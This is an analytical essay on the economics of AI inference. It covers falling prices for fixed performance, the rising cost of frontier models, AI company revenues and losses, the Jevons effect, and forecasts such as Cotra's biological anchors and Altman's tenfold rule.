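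The physical limits on energy are much further away. Erasing one binary digit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A chip that draws 1,400 watts and performs 5,000 trillion operations a second uses about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 100 million times that minimum. Each operation involves many digits, and moving data along wires also takes energy, so ordinary chips will stop improving long before they close that gap. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take about 16 years.

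## What AI users spend and what AI companies lose

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper after models first reach it, but many customers keep moving to newer models that can do more. Their bills depend on what those models cost to run and how much work customers give them. Total spending on AI rose steeply in 2026. OpenAI nevertheless lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so some people suspect investors are paying for part of every answer.

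### Why the best model costs more each year

Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. The rates are rough because each test had only five to seven record holders. Newer models cost more to run, even though the price of tokens fell, because they were larger and wrote more reasoning. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run once through SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

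This can be true even as older abilities get cheaper. In the invented example below, the cost of any fixed level of performance falls to a fifth each year, while each year's best model costs five times as much to run as the previous year's best did when it was new.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance of year 1 | $1 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Best performance of year 2 | – | $5 | $1 |
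| Best performance of year 3 | – | – | $25 |

By year 3, a buyer satisfied with year 1 performance pays 4 cents, while a buyer who always wants the best pays $25. At any one date, each step up in performance costs 25 times as much as the one before. But the price of any given level falls fivefold each year, so the price of the best performance rises fivefold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in test scores was associated with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved fast enough to go from 50% to 79% in a year. Models that cost the same to run improved only enough to go from 50% to 66%, which is about half as much on the stretched scale the researchers use. Adjusting for cost also removes about a fifth of the progress in fixing software bugs and 15% of the progress in competition mathematics. These are correlations, and they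 depend on the sample. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost made no difference to the trend.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that better results will keep requiring more spending per task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Ord thinks this training makes language models more useful mainly by letting them benefit from longer outputs.

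He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same output length, the reasoning model did only slightly better on competition mathematics. Most of its lead came from writing about 30 times as much text.

Ord then uses charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used 100 times as much computing to answer questions, its score in competition mathematics rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning therefore raised the score by about half as much as a tenfold increase at the time of use. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from 100 times as much at the time of use.

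This was a good deal for developers while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. If it adds 1% to the cost of all other training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by about 9%. Once it costs as much as all other training, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading developers were close to that point, and that most further gains from reinforcement learning would have to come from longer outputs. A developer pays for training once, but longer outputs add to the cost every time a model does the job.

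Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But he doubts that the cost of a given task stays high for long.

Denain's main example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach it. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, so the cost of reaching that score fell from about $190 to $70, or roughly threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold in a year, the low end of the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that Denain considers typical. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $2,000 two years later if prices fell fivefold a year, or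 $500 if they fell 10-fold.

Denain also thinks the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because it comes from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had partly removed. In a study that used far less computing, one training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. If developers doubled the slope in Ord's example, they would need 100 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times.

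Ord's argument still holds for a buyer who needs a new ability as soon as it exists. But it does not reliably predict what the same job will cost later, since the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold. The results in competition mathematics are also some evidence against his argument. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped a great deal there, but most of the progress remained after they adjusted for cost.

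Denain's case has gaps too. He warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, and that very small models may never become good general agents. No study has yet shown that completing ordinary tasks is getting cheaper. Even if it is, a company that moves on to harder work whenever its old work gets cheap will keep paying the high initial price.

### What heavy users spend

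OpenAI's researchers show how much AI people may use when they do not pay for it themselves. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

Spending $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At a combined price of $3.50 per million tokens, $2,400 buys almost 700 million tokens, far more than anyone could read in a day. Agents use this many because they work for hours and repeatedly process long files. The work costs OpenAI less than $2,400 a day, because it pays for the computing rather than the list price. An outside company with the same bill would probably ask its staff to use cheaper models for routine steps.

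According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the 12 months to September 2026. Together they spent $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers made up the other 26% of revenue. They spent about $230 each, close to the $240 annual cost of a $20 monthly subscription.

Most of Anthropic's growth came from business customers who pay by use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these customers supplied $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, when total revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier. (An S-1 is the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public.) Customers who pay by use have no fixed ceiling on their bills, so letting agents run overnight can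 affect their budgets more than a change in the price per token.

### Price changes and usage limits

List prices have both risen and fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in August 2025 and $14 for GPT-5.2 four months later, 40% more. In November 2025 Anthropic priced Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of what it charged for the previous Opus model. During 2026 OpenAI made "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its revenue grew faster afterwards. New models and agents arrived in the same period, so the price cuts may explain only part of the growth.

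Large customers often pay less than the list price. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers lower token prices to businesses that sign multiyear contracts and commit to a minimum spend.

Sellers can also raise the effective price by giving subscribers less for the same fee. If a plan's weekly allowance falls from 40 hours of use to 30, a subscriber who always uses all of it pays a third more per hour. Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions in August 2025, after one customer on a $200 monthly plan used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI at list prices. Such limits ration a scarce service and affect only the heaviest users.

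Some rented chips have also become more expensive. Amazon cut its rental prices for several kinds of AI chip by up to 45% in June 2025, but in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips by 15%, from about $34.60 to $39.80 an hour. Companies that need extra capacity quickly may pay more still. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, but only 1.72 times in the third. Sacra reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing for the drop. At the third-quarter ratio, Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter was about $9.9 billion.

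The memory shortage especially raises the cost of long outputs. A model can process a whole prompt in one parallel pass, but it has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each token it writes. PitchBook (2026) says this is why Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus models, and OpenAI six times as much on some of its models.

### When a lower price raises total spending

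In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Better engines made steam power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that they outweighed the coal saved. Economists call this the Jevons effect.

Whether it occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is *ε* and nothing else changes, then:

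- quantity bought is proportional to price^(−*ε*)
- total spending, which is price times quantity, is proportional to price^(1−*ε*).

As the price falls, spending rises if *ε* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table applies this to the two leading estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices. Each cell gives the amount used and the total spent after a year, as multiples of their starting levels.

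| Elasticity | Price falls 40% | Price falls 13-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Use 1.3, spending 0.8 | Use 3.6, spending 0.3 |
| 1 | Use 1.7, spending 1 | Use 13, spending 1 |
| 1.5 | Use 2.2, spending 1.3 | Use 47, spending 3.6 |

The same threshold applies to the use of chips and electricity when a lower price comes entirely from better efficiency. When a task needs half as much computing and therefore costs half as much, total computing rises only if people run more than twice as many tasks.

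British lighting shows how easy it is to mistake other causes for the Jevons effect. Between 1800 and 2000, the price of light fell more than 3,000-fold and use per person rose 6,500-fold, which suggests an elasticity of about 1.1. But incomes also rose 15-fold. If people would have bought 15 times as much light at an unchanged price, the lower price explains only a 430-fold increase, and the elasticity is about 0.8.

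AI companies' revenue is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If its prices fell 40% over that year, it sold about five times as much. That would imply an elasticity above 3 if lower prices were the only cause, but newer models can do work that older ones could not do at any price, and many companies were using agents for the first time. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, far more than its price changes can explain.

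Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above 1. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 40% fall in price would raise spending by about 5%. The long-run response could be larger, because companies need time to reorganise their work around a cheaper service.

### What the losses show about prices

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). With that pay included, the company spent about $23.5 billion, or $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

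A company that spends $2.35 for every dollar of revenue may still charge more for its answers than they cost to produce. Suppose a company sells answers for $10 that cost $4 to serve, then spends $12 developing its next model and $3 on offices and advertising. It loses $9 overall but makes $6 on the answers, so selling fewer of them would increase the loss.

Particle News puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and the cost of delivering what it sold at about $7.5 billion. That left about 43% of revenue for other expenses, compared with 30% in 2024, based on the figures in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Research and development cost about $19.18 billion in 2025, and sales and marketing about $5.73 billion.

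A company has some freedom in how it classifies its costs, and could count the computing for free users of its chatbot as marketing. But even if OpenAI had spent its entire sales and marketing budget on serving users, the total cost of serving them would have been $13.2 billion, almost exactly equal to its revenue.

Anthropic's figures are stronger. Kahn reports that the company spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. These figures give the 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The company spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, which brings the total to $12.1 billion, still well below revenue.

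The growth rates Kahn gives imply that Anthropic had about $1.2 billion of revenue and about $1 billion of serving costs a year earlier. Revenue rose from 1.1 times the cost of serving customers to 6.8 times. If the average price per token stayed roughly level, the cost of serving a token fell about sixfold in a year, and the company kept most of the saving. A shift towards more expensive models or a change in how the company classifies its costs could explain part of the difference.

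Investors have covered little of Anthropic's spending so far. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of revenue. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Its net losses look very large mainly because certain notes held by investors become worth more as the company's value rises, and accounting rules require it to record that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

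Showing that a company sells inference below cost requires knowing the revenue from a particular service and the cost of the chips, buildings, power and staff that deliver it. The result could differ between services. At Anthropic's average margin, a $200-a-month plan loses money on a subscriber who uses $2,000 worth of AI at list prices, which costs about $300 to serve, but makes money on one who uses $300 worth, which costs less than $50. Free users of ChatGPT bring in little directly. OpenAI began showing them advertisements in February 2026, and by August its advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 2% of the company's annualised revenue.

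Investors do subsidise OpenAI in a broader sense, because its customers do not pay enough to cover its research. To break even in the third quarter without cutting costs or losing customers, it would have had to charge about 2.35 times as much. A price that falls 13-fold a year would offset an increase of that size in four months, and one that falls 40% a year would take about 20 months. Removing the subsidy would therefore raise prices a lot once, but it could undo only a small part of the long-run fall.

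A subsidy makes prices fall faster only while it is growing relative to sales. OpenAI's adjusted loss shrank from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, even as the company cut prices.

### Checking against open-weight prices

Open-weight prices help test whether subsidies explain the falling price of AI, because the companies that host these models have little markup to cut and did not pay to develop them. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices for the best-value open-weight models fell each year by about 90% as much as prices for all best-value models on GPQA Diamond, and 63% as much in competition mathematics, measured in logarithms. On these estimates, a growing subsidy from the developers of closed models could account for at most the remaining 10% and 37%, and shrinking profit margins would have the same effect.

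The 87% price gap between open-weight and closed models with the same score also suggests that closed models sell for more than they cost to serve, although closed models may be larger and therefore more expensive to run.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of an open-weight model, published figures for its own service in early 2025. Over 24 hours the service used an average of about 1,800 chips, which would have cost $87,072 to rent at $2 per chip-hour. The tokens it processed would have sold for $562,027 at the list prices of DeepSeek's reasoning model. Actual income was much lower, because many users paid nothing and others paid less than the list price. Still, sales at list prices would have brought in more than six times the rental cost of the chips, even though those prices were far below what OpenAI charged for o1.

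Hosting prices are imperfect evidence because some hosts have investors who will accept losses, and some may sell time on idle chips for less than its full cost. Gundlach and colleagues excluded free offers, which they considered promotions, and found that a model's lowest price sometimes rose when a cheap host stopped offering it. But subsidies could produce a steady fall of more than fourfold only if investors subsidised many competing hosts by more each year.

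Developers could still have to sell below full cost. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it no matter how little its customers use, while many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. If demand fell short, Anthropic would do better to sell the spare capacity cheaply than to leave it idle, just as the owners of surplus fibre networks sold theirs cheaply.

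## Forecasts that depend on AI prices

The return on Anthropic's commitment to buy $475 billion of cloud computing depends on demand for AI and the price customers will pay for it. Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities and how much work it will do also depend on price trends. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Cotra's assumptions about prices

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, she wrote the report for her employer, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by a human brain, to estimate how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. She then projected how much computing a developer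 could buy, adjusted for better methods:

effective computing = money spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI later built an interactive forecasting model from the same three factors. Two of them, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms, determine how fast the cost of training an AI of fixed ability falls. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra assumed the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. The table compares these rates with Epoch AI's two estimates of hardware progress and with the algorithmic rate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast.

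| Yearly improvement | Cotra | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3- to 1.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | About 3-fold |
| Both together | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 3.9- to 4.5-fold |
| Both together, over five years | 11- to 23-fold | 900- to 1,800-fold |

Cotra's forecast was about right for hardware but far too low for algorithms. She meant her rates to cover 2025 to 2100, so most of the period is still ahead, but they were already well below the actual rates when it began.

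Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, a 2012 model, with about a 44th of the computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the test instead understated progress, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left, while the hardest tasks still had many. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in prices, which fell much faster for high scores than for low ones.

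The 3-fold figure is not settled either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3-fold to 4-fold a year, including the one by Gundlach and colleagues, but argues that they agree only by coincidence because they measure different things. A separate study led by Gundlach suggests that most algorithmic gains depend on ever larger training runs. If so, Cotra's lower rate could still prove more accurate once those runs stop growing.

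Cotra also set the starting price of computing too high. In 2022 she raised her estimate of computing per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14, to account for a chip two to three times as powerful, discounts that made computing two to three times cheaper for big companies, and fuller use of each chip. At the rate of progress she assumed, hardware would have taken six to nine years to improve that much.

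A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, did worse on hardware in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports that they expected the price of computing to halve only every 4.1 years. One estimate in Epoch AI's survey of GPU price trends supports a similar rate, with performance per dollar doubling every 4.4 years. But by 2023, a dollar already bought more computing than they had forecast for 2024. Some had used old data and unknowingly predicted that prices would be higher than they already were at the time.

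### How much the date moves

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's range for the computing needed covers more than 20 factors of ten, and expresses doubt that her arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. An error of one or two factors of ten in cost is small compared with that range, but even a tenfold error takes years to make up if costs fall slowly.

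With Cotra's original inputs, the model gave a 46% chance that a developer could afford the necessary computing by 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance was about 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the difference arose because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and the price of computing to fall more slowly. They did not accept the model, and thought transformative AI even less likely than it implied.

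Faster progress moves the forecast date earlier. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the expected date of human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody can check the new date yet, but the model's inputs have changed enough to make the original forecast obsolete.

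Efficiency matters even more in Tadepalli's forecast of whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without more chips or more human researchers. In his model, this requires AI to take over more research tasks and to do each one with less computing. The second condition holds if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the work each chip can do. His central estimate is that each doubling of research doubles the work per chip 1.07 times, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the condition could easily hold or fail.

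The acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

### Altman's tenfold rule

In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He contrasted this with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, Altman's rate is about five times as fast.

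The 150-fold figure does not match GPT-4o's price. On Epoch AI's combined measure, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at launch and GPT-4o cost $7.50, a fivefold fall in 14 months. Altman probably meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024. It cost 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, or 1/200 and 1/100 of GPT-4's prices. The price fell about 4-fold a year if GPT-4 is compared with GPT-4o, and about 43-fold a year if it is compared with GPT-4o mini. Neither rate is close to tenfold, and two models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

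Altman's rule of a tenfold fall each year has held up fairly well for the lowest price of a fixed test score. Roodman and Bye's average of 13-fold a year is slightly faster, and the 5- to 10-fold range of Gundlach and colleagues is slightly slower. Individual cases vary widely. Under the rule, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond would have fallen about 30-fold in just under 18 months from January 2025, but it fell 725-fold. The price of scoring 27% on FrontierMath would have fallen 4.6-fold in the eight months to December 2025, but on Denain's figures it fell only about threefold.

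A constant rate also doesn't account for the way price declines slow as a given level of performance ages. If the decline slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year, as on the path based on Roodman and Bye's figures, Altman's rule would overestimate the price for about the first three years and eight months and underestimate it after that. The rule also overstates the price decline across the whole market, where Zhu finds that quality-adjusted list prices fell by only about 40% a year.

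According to Fortune (2025), Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI seemed about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase echoes Strauss's prediction about electricity and is a much stronger claim than saying that prices fall tenfold each year. OpenAI still has good reason to meter its services, because heavy use by agents costs it far more than light use.

### How many agents the chips could run

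Forecasters also use the cost of running a model to estimate how much work AI could do. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session of a model that can carry out tasks as one agent. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye start from projected shipments of that memory from 2025 to 2027. They work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 it could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

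The answer depends heavily on the model. The table combines their figures with those from Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, equal to the combined hours of 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs.

| Model assumed | Agents running at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | About 140–250 million |
| Range for frontier models | 30–170 million | 140–720 million |
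| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even at the lowest figure, the agents would work more hours than all of them combined. But the upper figure of nearly 2 billion applies only to work that the cheaper model can do. If half the chips ran Claude Fable 5 and half ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, there would be 15 to 30 million Claude agents and 950 million DeepSeek agents. The total would be almost useless for estimating how much difficult work the agents could do.

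Falling costs would narrow the gap. If better algorithms tripled every year the number of agents of a given ability that each chip could run, then after three to four years the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents as capable as Claude Fable 5. Cheaper hardware would not raise the number, because the estimate already fixes the supply of chips.

Counting hours also leaves out speed. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a personal blog post from March 2026, gives a much lower count of 6.8 million "digital employees". It estimates that they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people, but would be no faster than a person at clicking through ordinary desktop software, partly because agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

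An earlier forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on only 6% of the company's computing power. That date has not yet come, and the forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency before then.

Li and Bye also estimate that the agents would generate $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in annual revenue if 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices. AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. The revenue range seems to correspond to the 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5. If so, each agent serving paying customers would generate about $440,000 a year, or $50 for every hour it ran.

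Duane McMullen, a commenter on the article, objected that prices have been halving every quarter, so current prices are a poor assumption. He is only partly right. If a task gets cheaper because it needs less computing, the same chips can do more tasks, and revenue stays the same as long as customers want all those tasks done. Revenue falls if the hourly price of using a chip falls or if chips stand idle. Li and Bye therefore see demand as the main uncertainty and warn of a possible glut of agents. However, Sevilla found that demand for tokens is growing faster than supply, which points towards a shortage, at least for now.

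### When an AI becomes cheaper than a person

Suppose a job takes a person an hour and costs the employer $50, and an AI can do it equally well for $500. If the AI's price falls by a factor *f* each year, the number of years until the two cost the same is

*t* = ln(*A*/*H*) / ln *f*

Here *A* is the AI's cost today and *H* is the cost of the human hour. If someone has to check the AI's work, the cost of checking is subtracted from *H*, because the AI and the checker together must cost less than $50.

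The table uses three rates. Tenfold is Altman's rule, threefold is close to the estimate for better algorithms alone, and 1.4-fold is in the middle of the range for better hardware alone.

| | 10-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI costs $500, no checking | 1 year | 2.1 years | 6.8 years |
| AI costs $500, plus $40 of checking | 1.7 years | 3.6 years | 11.6 years |
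| AI costs $5,000, no checking | 2 years | 4.2 years | 13.7 years |

An error in the estimate of today's cost matters much more when prices fall slowly. If the AI fails half the time and has to try again, each finished job costs twice as much on average. This delays the date by less than four months at the tenfold rate, but by about two years at the 1.4-fold rate. If checking the AI's work takes a full hour at the same wage, the AI never becomes cheaper, however fast its price falls.

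### Three positions on the trend

**The fast decline continues.** Altman's rule, if he means it as a forecast, is the simplest version of this position. Benjamin Dichter of CatalystNeuro estimates that prices fall 30-fold a year and finds that the decline is accelerating. Tabarrok describes the same trend as "Smarter and cheaper" but does not say how long it will last.

Computing is the best historical case for this view, and Altman uses it for comparison. Its price fell for six decades through several changes of technology, and fell faster after 1985 than before. But in its fastest decade it fell only 2.1-fold a year. The price of DNA sequencing fell faster than the price of AI for a year, but its decline then slowed sharply.

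On the slowing path described above, the price of a new ability falls about 37-fold in its first year. If the price of reaching the scores that models first achieved in late 2026 fell less than tenfold by late 2027, that would be strong evidence against this position.

**The decline slows towards the hardware rate.** Cotra's 2020 assumptions are close to this position, with hardware and algorithms together lowering costs less than twofold a year. She was writing about training, however, and in 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2040. A stronger argument for a slowdown is that developers can't indefinitely repeat some recent gains, such as those from shorter reasoning and lower markups.

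DNA sequencing is the closest precedent for a slowdown, because its cost fell much more slowly once laboratories had switched to new machines. The fall in AI prices may already be slowing similarly for the easiest tasks, as Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores. But Roodman and Bye found that the price of performance levels first reached two years earlier falls 4.7-fold a year, still far above the hardware rate. The forecast of a slowdown will look wrong if, in 2028, the price of performance levels first reached in 2024 is still falling at least threefold a year with little markup left to cut.

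**Old abilities get cheap while the best models stay expensive.** Prices can keep falling fast even if this is true, because it concerns buyers who keep moving to the newest model. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI says that reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Ord's argument about longer outputs leads to a similar view of the best models.

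In his essay "tokens are getting more expensive", Ethan Ding imagines a start-up that charges $20 a month, just enough to cover its costs, and expects to profit later as models get cheaper. He argues that the plan fails if customers always want the newest model and use more tokens each year.

In *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), David Rosenthal quotes Ding and compares AI companies to drug dealers whose customers face rising prices and need bigger doses for the same effect. But in Denain's example, newer models used far fewer tokens to reach the same FrontierMath score, which contradicts the claim about doses, at least for that score. Customers use more tokens mainly because they ask for harder work.

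Nvidia's chips are a good precedent for this third position. The newest ones cost several times as much as those of 2016, even though each unit of performance is far cheaper. A company that always bought the newest chip paid more each time, while one that needed only 2016 performance paid far less. The position would be in doubt if several record-setting models in a row cost no more to run than the models they replaced.
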